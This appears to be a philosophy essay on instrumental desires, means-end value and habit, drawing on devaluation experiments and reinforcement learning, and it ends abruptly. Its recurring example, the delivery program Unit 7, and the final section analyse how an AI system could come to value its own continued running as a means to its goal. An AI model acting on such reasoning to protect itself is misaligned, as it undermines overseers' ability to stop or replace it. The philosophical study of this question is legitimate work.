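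On Broome's view, intending to get a drink does not give the traveller a reason to insert the coin. If it did, people could create reasons for foolish acts just by intending foolish things. Way gives the example of a student who intends to pass a class and believes that she can do so only by cheating. It doesn't follow that she ought to cheat. Broome and others defend a principle that she ought not to combine intending to pass, believing that cheating is necessary, and not cheating. She can comply by giving up the intention to pass. Critics object that she could comply equally well by dropping the belief, even if the evidence supports it.

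Broome's account of means and ends is compatible with the Humean theory, since the traveller might intend to get a drink only because she wants one. The conflict arises when reasoning starts from a belief about what one ought to do. Southwood explains in *The Motivation Question* that Broome's book *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) sets out to explain how believing that one ought to do something can cause one to intend to do it. Broome's answer is that we can bring ourselves to intend it by reasoning. A Humean like Sinhababu can accept reasoning from one intention to another, but will say that reasoning from "I ought to" produces an intention only in people who already have a desire that the action would serve.

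### How much of the desire reaches the coin

Broome's valid argument needs the coin to be the only way to get a drink. Usually there are several ways, none of them certain, and the traveller has to decide how much each is worth to her. Suppose that the drink is worth 10 to her, that she has no other way to get one, and that she thinks the machine works four times in five. The value that the drink gives to inserting the coin is

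0.8 × 10 = 8

Then another passenger tells her that the machine works only 5 per cent of the time, and the value of inserting the coin falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She is as thirsty as before, and the drink is still worth 10 to her. A change in one belief has removed most of the value of the means without changing what she wants for its own sake.

The calculation also shows that a means-end belief alone gives the means no value. If she did not care about the drink, its value would be 0, and putting in the coin would have a value of 0 even if she were completely confident in the machine. Humeans think that in all motivation, a desire supplies the value and beliefs pass it on. Nagel can accept the multiplication but deny that the drink's value of 10 has to come from a desire, so both sides can accept Broome's principle about expected goodness.

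When the traveller might get a drink anyway, the sum has to count only the difference that the coin makes:

value of a means = (chance of the end with it − chance of the end without it) × value of the end

Suppose a friend may bring drinks, so she already has a 60 per cent chance of one. If the coin would raise this to 90 per cent, it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. A means can be worth nothing even if it would help to cause the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would cancel the effect of the first, then combine with the first to form a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would help to cause the relief, but the doctor has no reason to give it.

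A necessary means may be worth little too. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate can't review a book unless he accepts the commission, but he probably won't write the review even if he accepts. If a finished review is worth 10 and he has a one in ten chance of writing it, accepting is worth 1, before we subtract the trouble he would cause the editor.

Longer chains of means need more care because a means to a means can defeat the original end. The encyclopedia's example is Kenny, who needs both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is a means to the display, and baking a giant loaf is a way of baking a loaf, but the giant loaf would use up the flour for the cake. If Kenny passes value along the chain one link at a time, the giant loaf looks worthwhile. But it is worth nothing, because baking it rules out the display,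 as he would see if he asked how likely the display is once he has baked it.

The same calculation applies to Unit 7, the delivery program. Suppose the parcel's arrival by noon has a value of 10, and the chance of this is 90 per cent if the program keeps running and 20 per cent if it doesn't. Continuing to run is then worth (0.9 − 0.2) × 10 = 7. If Unit 7 learns that another courier is ready to take over with the same 90 per cent chance, the value of continuing drops to 0, although its goal has not changed.

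## Whether wanting the means is a separate desire

If Finlay is right, wanting a drink already includes being motivated to get one, and so being motivated to put a coin in the machine. The traveller can truthfully say "I want to put a coin in". But this doesn't settle whether she has a second desire. Two philosophers could agree about everything she does and still disagree about how many states of mind she is in.

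### A desire made of a desire and a belief

Michael Smith gives the best-known answer in his part of the symposium *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt, 2004). He says that wanting the means is just the complex state of wanting the end and having the means-end belief, when these stand in "a suitable relation". Someone who owns a left shoe and a matching right shoe owns a pair, but the pair isn't a third item. Similarly, for Smith, the traveller's wish to insert the coin isn't a third state in addition to the desire for the end and the means-end belief.

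Smith mentions a suitable relation because people can fail to connect what they want with what they know. Alex Gregory imagines someone who wants to sell more widgets and has enough information to work out that a new website layout would help. If she is tired, or the inference is long, she may never come to want the new layout. On Smith's view, she has the desire and the relevant beliefs, but they are not yet suitably related.

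Smith also disagrees with philosophers who think that instrumental rationality is about choosing or intending the right means. He takes it to be coherence between what people want for its own sake and their means-end beliefs. Only some of those beliefs are about actions anyone could take. The traveller may believe that cooler weather would make her less thirsty, and so want the weather to change, though she has no choice to make about it.

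Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder similarly regard instrumental desires as mere manifestations of people's intrinsic desires and beliefs (*In Praise of Desire*, 2014). Sinhababu says we shouldn't count these combinations of desire and belief as desires. So when he says that reasoning creates a desire for the coin, he means only that it joins the traveller's desire for the drink to her belief about the machine. He and Smith agree about what is in her mind, but disagree about whether to call the combination a desire.

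The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a reason for setting such desires aside in a blog post, *theorizing about desire* (2008). Someone mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. We would ordinarily say that she wants to eat it, but we can explain her behaviour at least as well by saying that she wants a pleasant taste and mistakenly believes the apple will provide it. This also helps explain why she will lose interest once she discovers the mistake. Chappell is mainly interested in which desires should carry weight when we evaluate things, and for that purpose he would count only ultimate ones. That seems right about the apple, since giving it to her would do her no favour. But her desire to eat it may still be a real state of mind, even if it deserves no weight.

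Ordinary reports of what people want don't settle the matter either. In *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, Dealy (2024) says he wants a new car. It is also true that he wants both a new car and an even number of hairs on his head, because he would then have the car. But he never daydreams about this combination, and he wouldn't be disappointed to get the car and have an odd number of hairs. Dealy calls the desire for the combination "idle". A "working" desire does what desires do, such as directing attention, causing pleasure at the thought of success and producing a felt pull. The traveller's remark about the coin may be true even if she has no separate working desire to insert it.

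### Jane and the two meanings of "fully rational"

Cox examines an argument for the constitutive view that starts from what rationality requires. Jane wants to keep her health and believes that exercise is a means to it. If she is also fully rational, it seems she must want to exercise, at least a little. One explanation of this necessity is that her desire to exercise simply consists in her meeting those three conditions. The two rival explanations are that meeting the conditions partly consists in wanting to exercise, or that some other fact about Jane underlies both. Neither rival looks promising at first, so the constitutive view appears to be the best explanation.

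Cox replies that "fully rational" can mean two things. The first is that Jane conforms to every principle of rationality. If one of these principles requires people to want the means to their ends, then she can't conform to them all without wanting to exercise. So the connection is necessary, but only because wanting to exercise is part of what makes her fully rational. Cox compares this to a law that requires people to pay their taxes by the end of the financial year. Anyone who has fully obeyed the law by then has paid, but this doesn't show that paying consists in obeying the law, because paying is one part of obeying it.

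"Fully rational" can also mean that Jane is disposed to conform to the principles and that nothing gets in the way. In this sense, her being fully rational no longer necessitates the desire to exercise, though the disposition might seem a better ingredient for the desire because she could have it before she wanted to exercise. Sydney Shoemaker, an American philosopher whom Cox quotes, compared a person's rationality to the dryness of the powder in a bomb. Dry powder explodes when lit only because of the laws of nature, and the explosion is a further event. Jane's disposition might likewise cause a further state, the desire to exercise.

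A defender might add that Jane must manifest the disposition as well as have it. Cox answers that manifesting it partly consists in coming to want to exercise, so the explanation again includes what it was supposed to explain. He raises the same difficulty for Smith's "suitable relation". The relation does not guarantee the desire if it only triggers the disposition, and it already includes the desire if it obtains only once the disposition has manifested itself.

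This objection originally concerned self-knowledge. Shoemaker held that when a rational person has a belief, her belief that she has it is "nothing over and above" the first belief plus her rationality, intelligence and grasp of the concepts. Amy Kind objected in 2003 that he was relying on two senses of "rational". Cox says that philosophers of introspection generally accept her point, but that those who write about instrumental desire have not noticed that it applies to them too.

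Smith could still try to describe the suitable relation without mentioning the desire for the means, perhaps as a link in memory between Jane's wish for health and her belief about exercise. But reflecting on what rationality requires can't settle whether wanting to exercise is just having such a link.

### How desires for means come and go

Cox rejects this argument, but he thinks there is a good one for the constitutive view. Jane begins to want to exercise when she learns that it will keep her healthy, and she stops wanting to if she decides that it won't. Cox asks what sort of mind would behave like this. He assumes that a desire is whatever state plays a certain role in a person, such as disposing her to pursue something. Jane's wish for health and her belief about exercise might cause a third state that plays the role of a desire to exercise, as the separate-state view holds. Alternatively,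 the wish and the belief might play that role together, with no third state.

Cox treats this as an empirical question about which states in Jane play which roles. A sufficiently advanced cognitive science could answer it by identifying those states. Until then, we can only ask which hypothesis better explains what we already know about how people behave.

Of the considerations, Cox gives the least weight to economy. Suppose someone has one end and knows of twenty means to it. On the constitutive view, she needs one desire and twenty beliefs, or 21 states. If she also has a separate desire for each means, she has 41, and something has to keep the extra twenty up to date. But a mind that stores fewer conclusions may have to work them out more often, so having fewer states isn't clearly more economical.

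Cox gives more weight to the argument that a separate desire to exercise would be redundant. Jane's wish for health, her belief about exercise and her rationality already dispose her to exercise, so the separate desire would add nothing. Cox notes that Arpaly and Schroeder make a similar observation. This shows that we don't need the extra desire to explain why Jane exercises, but living things often have more than they need, as most people have two kidneys and could live with one. The desire might also be useful when Jane forgets why she exercises, even if it adds nothing to her motivation while she remembers.

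Cox relies most on how these desires disappear. Smith called it "a striking fact" that they vanish immediately when someone loses either the desire for the end or the means-end belief. If another desire had merely helped cause Jane's wish to exercise, Smith saw no reason why the wish should end when that desire did, any more than a fire must go out when the match that lit it does.

Cox thinks Smith draws this conclusion too quickly, because some effects last only as long as their causes. A lamp stays on only while the switch is on, and Jane's desire could depend on its basis in the same way. But the separate-state view has to assume this dependence, whereas the constitutive view already implies it, because a combination can't outlast its parts. Cox also thinks such a causal link would sometimes fail, leaving instrumental desires that persist after their basis has gone, and he says nobody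 has observed any.

The argument depends mostly on this last claim. Cox states the pattern only for people who are fully rational, and a fully rational person would give up a pointless desire whether or not it was a separate state. Dealy also describes the pattern, but says only that such desires tend to vanish when their supporting beliefs do.

### CoffeeWorld and the shopping list

In *Structural Rationality in Desire* (2025), Gregory claims that stray instrumental desires are common. The paper mainly defends a rational requirement to desire the means to one's ends, according to a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work. Nobody could be required to form a separate desire for the means if there were no such thing, so he has to argue against the constitutive view first.

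Suppose a man wants pleasure, believes that a café called CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, and so comes to want to go there next week. A friend then tells him that the coffee is awful, and he believes it but doesn't think about his plans. If asked, he would say that CoffeeWorld's coffee is bad and, on another occasion, that he wants to go there next week. This conflict can last as long as he doesn't hear both questions together. On the constitutive view, he stopped wanting to go as soon as he believed his friend, because his belief that the coffee was pleasant was part of the desire. Gregory finds this implausible, because adjusting our desires to new information takes mental work.

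Smith could answer that the man now wants to visit CoffeeWorld for its own sake. Desires do sometimes change this way. Someone might take up ballet to impress a person he is in love with and gradually come to value it for itself. But if we remind the man that he wanted to go only for the coffee, he will probably lose the desire at once. Gregory says we wouldn't expect this of a desire that had become intrinsic.

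It is less clear that the leftover desire is still instrumental. According to the philosopher Donald Hubin, whether a desire is basic or derived from others depends on how it is now related to the person's other desires and beliefs, not on its history. We could condition someone to associate turning on taps with the pleasure of a cool drink until she wanted to turn on taps for its own sake. Her desire would then be basic, although it grew out of a liking for cool drinks. The man no longer has the belief that made CoffeeWorld attractive, so if his desire is still derivative, this must be because it would disappear when he noticed that the belief had gone.

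A defender of the constitutive view could also reply that the man's old belief about the coffee may have survived alongside the new one and still support his desire. People sometimes keep a belief that they have rejected, as when someone who has given up yoga still finds herself thinking that she has a class on Wednesday. The man's answer to the question about the coffee shows that he has the new belief, but not that he has lost the old one. If he absent-mindedly recommends the coffee to a colleague, he probably still has the old belief. If he consistently warns people about the coffee and still looks forward to his visit, the desire seems to have outlasted the belief. Laboratory studies can test this kind of persistence more directly.

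Gregory's other argument is about memory. Someone who goes to the supermarket wanting eggs, milk and honey may remember that she wants milk but have forgotten why. She memorised the list so that she wouldn't have to go through her reasons in the shop. If wanting milk consisted in wanting something else and believing that milk would help, she would have to recall those other states to recall that she wanted milk. Gregory thinks it more plausible that she stored the desire for milk separately, and he compares this to ordinary inference. A creature could work out from the rain that the market is closed each time it needed to know, but it makes more sense to store the conclusion.

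Gregory admits that this argument is not decisive. The shopper's original desire and belief might dispose her to think of milk when she is in the shop, without her thinking of what she originally desired or believed. He considers this possible but contrived. A less contrived reply is that she remembers a vaguer means-end belief, that milk is needed for something she has planned, and that this belief combines with her wish for her plans to succeed. This reply would save the constitutive view, but her desire for milk would no longer consist of the states that first explained it.

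### Replacing the desire with an intention

The man's leftover attitude to CoffeeWorld might also be an intention rather than a desire. Intentions typically resist reconsideration, which is partly why they are useful. If he has arranged to meet someone there, they can both plan their day only if he doesn't reconsider whenever he hears something new about the café.

In 2004 the philosopher David Chan made a more general proposal of this kind. He argued that we don't need the notion of an instrumental desire, meaning a desire for something because it would secure something else we want. He held that such desires have no motivational role of their own and that no other role requires them. On his account, the traveller's supposed desire for the coin is better understood as an intention to use it. Chan thinks this intention is so fundamentally different from her desire for the drink that we should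 treat them as different kinds of mental state. He therefore agrees with Smith that she has no further desire, but if intentions are states in their own right, he can allow that she has some further state. An attitude that outlasted its purpose would then be no problem for his account.

Whether Chan's view really differs from Smith's depends on what intentions are. Sinhababu proposes that an intention is a desire combined with a means-end belief that together are strong enough to cause the action. If so, replacing the desire for the coin with an intention still leaves us with that combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether attitudes such as wanting something and having it as a goal are fundamentally one mental state or many.

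Gregory doubts that anyone can intend to do something without wanting to do it at all. He also changes the example so that the man doesn't intend to go. Suppose CoffeeWorld is in a distant country that the man will never visit. He dreams of going because he has heard that the coffee is extraordinary, and then he learns that the local tourist board invented its reputation. He might go on wishing he could visit until he connected this discovery with his wish.

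Some desires for means are about other people's actions. Gregory imagines that some people are about to take Sarah to the dentist against her will to have a healthy tooth pulled. She wants to avoid unnecessary pain, so if she is rational she will want them to leave her alone. She has nothing to intend, because she has no choice in the matter. Chan could say that Sarah's wish is only her aversion to pain combined with a belief about what would prevent it, but then he needs Smith's account for such wishes.

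### Wanting a sign of good news

Parents may hope that their newborn's medical tests come back negative. They want negative results because these would be a sign that the baby is well. They know that the results won't make the baby healthy, and they don't care about the results for their own sake. Dealy calls such desires "signatory", a term from the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. Someone has a signatory desire for p if she wants something else, q, and wants p because she believes that p would be a sign of q but not a cause of it.

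Dealy argues that a desire to know doesn't explain every case, even if the parents want the test results as a means to knowing how their baby is. Tom has sent Judy a message asking whether she likes him, and he hopes she has answered "yes". Hackers then encrypt his messages so thoroughly that nobody will ever read them, but Tom still hopes that there is a "yes" among them. In another example, Patrick, who loves alligators, believes that an almost infallible predictor has spared an alligator's life only if she foresaw both that it would rain in Bangkok tomorrow and that he would never find out about the rain. Patrick hopes for the rain and does not want to know about it.

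So people can want something as a sign of something else they want, rather than for its own sake or as a means. Philosophers who call every non-intrinsic desire "instrumental" overlook these cases. The cases don't threaten the Humean theory, since Tom wants the "yes" only because he already wants Judy to like him. The constitutive view can also accommodate them by substituting a belief about signs for the means-end belief. They are harder for anyone who hopes to replace every derived desire with an intention, because Tom can't intend Judy to have sent a "yes".

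Dealy also describes a desire that may need no connecting belief. Yancy wants to know whether the miners are being poisoned, although he can do nothing for them. He doesn't want this knowledge for its own sake, since he would lose interest if he stopped caring about the miners. Dealy suggests that wanting something can be enough to make a person want to know whether it is so. If Dealy is right, Yancy's desire to know can't be a combination of a desire and a belief, though it might just be an aspect of his concern for the miners.

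Dealy's main example, Donny, raises a problem for the argument from redundancy. Donny believes that an almost infallible predictor has posted him a million dollars if and only if she predicted that he would bowl a strike tonight. He won't enjoy bowling one, and he expects doubts about it would keep him awake all night. But he wants a strike because it would be a sign that the money is coming. Dealy argues that this desire gives Donny a reason to bowl, at least from his own point of view. He wants a strike, he knows how to try for one, and if he had no reason to stay at home, we could criticise him for not going. Dealy thinks such reasons are inferior to reasons based on intrinsic desires, which can override them.

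Suppose the money is worth 100 to Donny, he bowls a strike three times in ten if he tries, and the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not he does. His chances of the money are then:

if he bowls: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32

if he stays at home: 0.05

If these are the chances that matter, bowling is worth (0.32 − 0.05) × 100 = 27. But the predictor has already posted or kept the money, and nothing Donny does tonight will change that. If only the difference he can make matters, bowling is worth 0. Decision theorists disagree about which calculation is right.

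On the first calculation, Donny's desire for the money and his beliefs about the predictor already favour bowling, so a separate desire for the strike would be as redundant as Jane's desire to exercise. On the second, they give him no motive to bowl. If he goes bowling anyway, his desire for the strike seems to move him in a way that the desire for the money and the beliefs alone would not have. Smith could reply that the desire for the money and the belief about the sign together make up the desire for the strike, and that this combination moves him. But then a desire for money would be moving Donny to do something he knows can't bring him any.

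### Perfect reasoners and people who overlook things

Gregory's requirement to want the means to one's ends is meant for people with limited attention. Suppose you would like your fingernails to be slightly shorter. A chainsaw would shorten them, but you are not irrational for having no desire to use one, since the thought has probably never occurred to you. Gregory therefore makes the requirement depend on attention. Let A mean that you have noticed that M is a means to something you want. Let W(E) and W(M) mean that you want the end and the means, and let B mean that you believe M is a means to E. The requirement is then

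A → Required: not [W(E) and B and not W(M)]

Once you notice the connection, the requirement forbids wanting the end and believing that M is a means to it without also wanting M. You can comply by wanting M, perhaps very weakly, or by giving up the end. Gregory puts A outside the brackets because otherwise you could comply just by thinking about something else.

A perfect reasoner would notice every such connection and respond at once to every change in her beliefs. If she had separate desires for means, they would appear and disappear exactly when the combinations of desires and beliefs did, so her behaviour could not show which view was true of her. This limits what we can learn from how a fully rational Jane gains and loses her desire to exercise. A desire can persist after its basis is gone only in someone who sometimes fails to update, which is why Gregory's best evidence comes from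 a man who isn't thinking about his plans when he hears about the coffee.

Limited attention also changes the argument from economy. A perfect reasoner with unlimited time could work out what she wants by starting from her ultimate ends every time she had to choose. Ordinary people save effort by starting from conclusions they have already reached, and Unit 7 could be designed to do the same. In Gregory's example, someone who wants to make a lasagne tonight can decide what to buy without asking why she wanted a lasagne.

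The danger is that she may reason from a desire that no longer serves her ends. Someone who wants happiness may want money as a means to it, and then want a well-paid job that will make her miserable. Gregory concludes that only ultimate desires can rationally require us to want the means to them, so her desire for money doesn't require her to want the job. Smith could also explain her mistake by saying that she thought about how the job would bring her money but not about how it would affect her happiness. But if she has stored the desire for money separately, she may never think to ask what she wanted the money for.

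## When a means keeps its pull after its purpose has gone

Someone who keeps chasing money after it has stopped making her happy may have a desire for money that has outlasted its purpose. But she may also be working late out of habit, or still hoping that the next pay rise will make her happy. Her long hours fit all three explanations. Psychologists have tried to separate such explanations with an experiment they first ran on rats.

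### Making a reward worthless

In a devaluation test, an animal first learns to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the reward worthless to the animal and lets it act again, but without delivering any reward. If a rat received food at this last stage, it could learn directly that the lever brings something nasty. Without food, it has to combine what it already knew about the lever with its new dislike of the food.

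Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then gave some of the rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. (Experimenters usually create an aversion by following the food with an injection that causes nausea.) The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the others. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so acquiring an aversion could not by itself explain the difference.

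These rats pressed to get the food, much as the traveller puts coins in the drinks machine to get a drink and will keep them if she is no longer thirsty. Longer training changed this. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 food pellets pressed less after the devaluation, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing even though they had learned to avoid the food.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats persist because they lose track of the connection between pressing and food, rather than because of repetition itself. This loss usually comes with repetition, since a rat that presses at a steady rate no longer finds out that pressing less brings less food. In support, he pointed out that even short training can make rats persist if the amount of food depends only loosely on how much they press.

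### Longer training in people

When de Wit, Kindt and colleagues published *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), they knew of only one experiment that had produced this effect in people, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009). Participants pressed one key to earn M&Ms and another to earn Fritos, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Afterwards, the 16 people who trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while the 15 who trained for three days kept pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments, the last two of which closely copied Tricomi's.

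| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
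| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In every experiment people responded less for the worthless outcome than for the valuable one. When the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, participants' responses to protect that wrist fell by an average of 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. Longer training made no reliable difference. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials seemed slightly less flexible than people with 4, but people with 96 did not.

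A few days of training may not be enough to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form one, and some took more than eight months. In Amsterdam, the people who trained for three days were more likely to report pressing without having to remember to, but they adjusted to the change as well as everyone else.

Tricomi later joined a larger attempt to repeat her experiment, by four laboratories in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. Pool, Gera and colleagues, in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (2022), found no effect of longer training at any of the sites. Of their 306 participants, 212 barely changed their behaviour after eating their fill of a snack, and this was about as common after one day of training (101 of 149) as after three (111 of 157). They suggest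 that most people had already formed a habit on the first day, so further training could add little. In an exploratory analysis of 199 participants, longer training did seem to produce habits in those who reported little anxiety and worry.

Perhaps many of these people still wanted the snack. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation* that participants did not have to eat it right away. Someone with a full stomach could keep pressing to earn food for later, to do well in the experiment, or to pass the time. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds, which were worth money, and then told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 participants, 71 sharply reduced their pressing for it, and most of the other 36 reduced it somewhat. More people adapted fully after three days of training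 (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), whereas one would expect fewer if training builds habits. The effect of stress did not reappear.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the four laboratories. They found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less tended to change their behaviour less, as one would expect if they still wanted it. But the correlation was weak (0.20), so some may still have been acting from habit. A warning about losing money may also make people stop and think, and so suppress a habit that would have continued if they had only been full. Even so, the money experiment shows why we can't infer from someone's persistence that her original purpose has gone.

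The other standard test for habits reverses the connection, so that responding now prevents the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López et al., 2025) reports that this test doesn't pick up trained habits in people either. Experimenters have had more success by giving people less time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with more training were more biased towards the practised set when they answered within about a second, but this bias had largely disappeared in answers that took two and a half seconds or more. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile app game that produced habits through longer training, though the most engaged players tended to stay flexible despite training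 more.

### Why a leftover habit need not be a leftover desire

Cox defends the constitutive view partly by arguing that nobody has observed an instrumental desire outlasting its basis. The rats that had earned 500 pellets kept pressing the lever after the food had lost its value, but this is a counterexample only if they wanted to press it, and they may not have. The usual explanation is that the sight of the lever had come to trigger the movement directly, whatever the movement led to.

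Imagine a commuter who buys coffee from the same machine every morning. He gives up coffee on his doctor's advice, but the next day he finds himself in front of the machine with a coin in his hand. On the action-based theory, his habit is not a desire, because it only disposes him to make one movement in one place. If the machine were moved to another platform, the habit wouldn't make him look for it.

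De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment that shows how closely a habit can depend on its surroundings. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of it there than people with weaker habits, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no such difference. If those with strong habits had eaten more because they wanted stale popcorn, they should have eaten more in the meeting room too.

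Seeking a new route is therefore good evidence of a desire, but it doesn't show what the desire is for. If the commuter goes looking for the machine, he probably still wants coffee. To show that he now wants to use the machine, he would have to turn down a free cup from a colleague and go looking for a machine anyway. Gregory's man, who still wants to visit CoffeeWorld after learning that its coffee is awful, would give similar evidence if his train were cancelled and he looked up the bus. Disappointment is a less useful sign, because interrupting a habit can also irritate people.

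Another experiment with rats comes closer to a leftover desire. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed as much as before, unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Pressing out of pure habit should not depend on what the rat has learned about the food. So these rats seem to have been pressing to get the pellets, and to have valued them as highly as when they were hungry until they learned what eating them was like when less hungry.

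If a rat wanted pellets only to relieve its hunger, its desire for them has outlasted the hunger. But a defender of the constitutive view could say that the rat wants something pleasant to eat and still believes, wrongly, that the pellets will be as pleasant as before. Its desire for pellets would then consist of that desire and that belief, both of which the rat still has.

### Allport's independent motives

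The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adults' motives regularly become independent of the needs that first produced them. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, compares a motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it. In his view, a motive's force is always in the present ("whatever drives, drives now"). He describes a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, yet longs for the sea more than ever. A miser may have learned thrift when he was desperately poor, and he becomes more miserly with age although he no longer needs to save.

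Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced all adult interests to a few instincts, and against Freud's followers, who traced them to sex. His opponent William McDougall objected that if a means could become a motive through use, our most practised skills should move us most strongly. Adults walk and dress themselves with great skill, but usually for some other purpose. Allport conceded this about perfected skills, but replied that a skill provides its own motivation only while someone is still mastering it. A learner is eager to drive, but once she can drive well, she drives only to get somewhere. Scholarship and craftsmanship can hold people's interest for life because nobody ever finishes learning or does perfect work.

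This reply fits the miser, since he can always have more money. But incompleteness can't be the whole explanation, because the washing-up never ends either and few people come to love it.

Some of Allport's evidence seems to concern habits rather than motives. He cites rats that for a time kept taking a long path to their goal after they had learned a shorter one, and rats that kept cleaning their ears a month after an experimenter had irritated the ears. His case of a reluctant mother is more convincing. At first she looks after her child only because she fears the law and the neighbours' gossip. Years later the child is a criminal who costs her money, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. A habit would hardly explain why she keeps supporting him through problems she has never faced before. Allport thought that a motive, unlike a reflex, overcomes obstacles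 and holds back conflicting impulses.

The miser is a harder case, because his original purpose may not have gone. He is no longer poor, but he may still fear poverty and believe he can never be safe enough. If so, he still wants money as a means to security. We could test this by guaranteeing him a comfortable income for life. If he trusted the guarantee and went on hoarding as eagerly as before, the desire for security would no longer explain his behaviour.

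Suppose the miser now loves money for its own sake. Smith can accept this, since the constitutive view is only about instrumental desires. Sinhababu can accept it too, as long as the miser came to love money through years of saving and not by reasoning from beliefs alone. But Smith can't easily accept that a man could still want money only as a means after losing either the end or the belief that money serves it.

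### Stored values and fresh plans

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, some systems keep the value they learned for an action after the action's purpose has gone, and others don't. Engineers can build either kind. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for each drink it brings its owners and 1 for tidying the room, and that pressing a button on a machine produces a drink four times in five.

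One design, which engineers call model-free, stores a single number for each action and adjusts it after each attempt. If the robot moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, the rule is

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

After long training, the value of pressing the button settles at around 8. Then the owners give up drinks, and the reward for bringing one drops to 0. The stored value is still 8, so the robot goes back to the button. The value falls to 7.2 after one unrewarded press and to 6.48 after two. If the robot always chooses the action with the higher value, it will press the button 20 times before the value falls below 1 and the robot starts tidying.

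A robot with a model-based design stores the probability that pressing the button produces a drink separately from the value of a drink. Before the change, it calculates that pressing is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. When it receives the new value of a drink, it calculates 0.8 × 0 = 0 and starts tidying without pressing again. Psychologists draw a similar contrast in animals (Shea 2008). Habits change only after considerable experience of not getting the reward, while goal-directed behaviour responds immediately when the reward loses its value.

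The parallel with human habits is less secure. De Wit and colleagues report that people who rely more on model-based learning do better in devaluation tests, but that model-free learning doesn't predict performance. An exploratory analysis in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* even linked model-free learning with goal-directed behaviour.

The constitutive view describes the planning robot well, which assigns pressing the button no separate value that could outlast the value of a drink. The other robot does have such a value, but it works like the commuter's habit. If someone moves the button, that value gives the robot no reason to search for it.

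Combining the two designs produces something more like a leftover desire. Suppose the machine takes tokens, and the robot has learned to treat having a token as worth 8. To save time, it now plans only how to get tokens and no longer calculates what they are for. When the owners give up drinks, the robot keeps collecting tokens, and if the usual cupboard is locked, it works out another way to get some. It will stop when it recalculates what a token is worth, so it has not come to value tokens for their own sake, as the miser may value money. On the action-based theory, this robot wants tokens, and its desire has outlasted the goal that made them worth having.

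## What the belief "I am that system" adds

The robot that kept collecting tokens wanted something outside itself. Unit 7 has to preserve Unit 7 for the parcel to arrive by noon. A program could work this out from the delivery schedule and still do nothing to protect itself, because it might not know that it is Unit 7.

### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor to warn the shopper spilling it that his sack was torn. The trail got thicker every time Perry went round the counter, but he never caught up with anyone. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

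Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was one he would express as "I am making a mess", and he argues that no name or description can replace the "I". The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he looked in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained it equally well.

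A belief about the right person isn't enough, either. Perry imagines seeing himself in a mirror at the end of the counter and taking the reflection for another man. He could then have pointed and said, truly, "he is making a mess", and he would have walked faster to catch the man.

More information about the world doesn't always tell someone which person in it he is. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know which possible world they live in, and so know every impersonal fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because each sees every part of the world equally well and can't tell where he is seeing it from. If one of them discovered that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would learn something new, even though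 he already knew every impersonal fact.

A machine could be in a similar position. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes an AI system that knows that certain systems should send their users regular updates, but sends none because it doesn't know that it is one of those systems. Ward distinguishes knowing that one is such a system from knowing facts about oneself. A language model could learn from its training data how a certain model is built without knowing that the description applies to it.

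### Two steps in Unit 7's reasoning

Unit 7's goal is that the parcel arrives by noon. Its reasoning from there to protecting itself has two steps:

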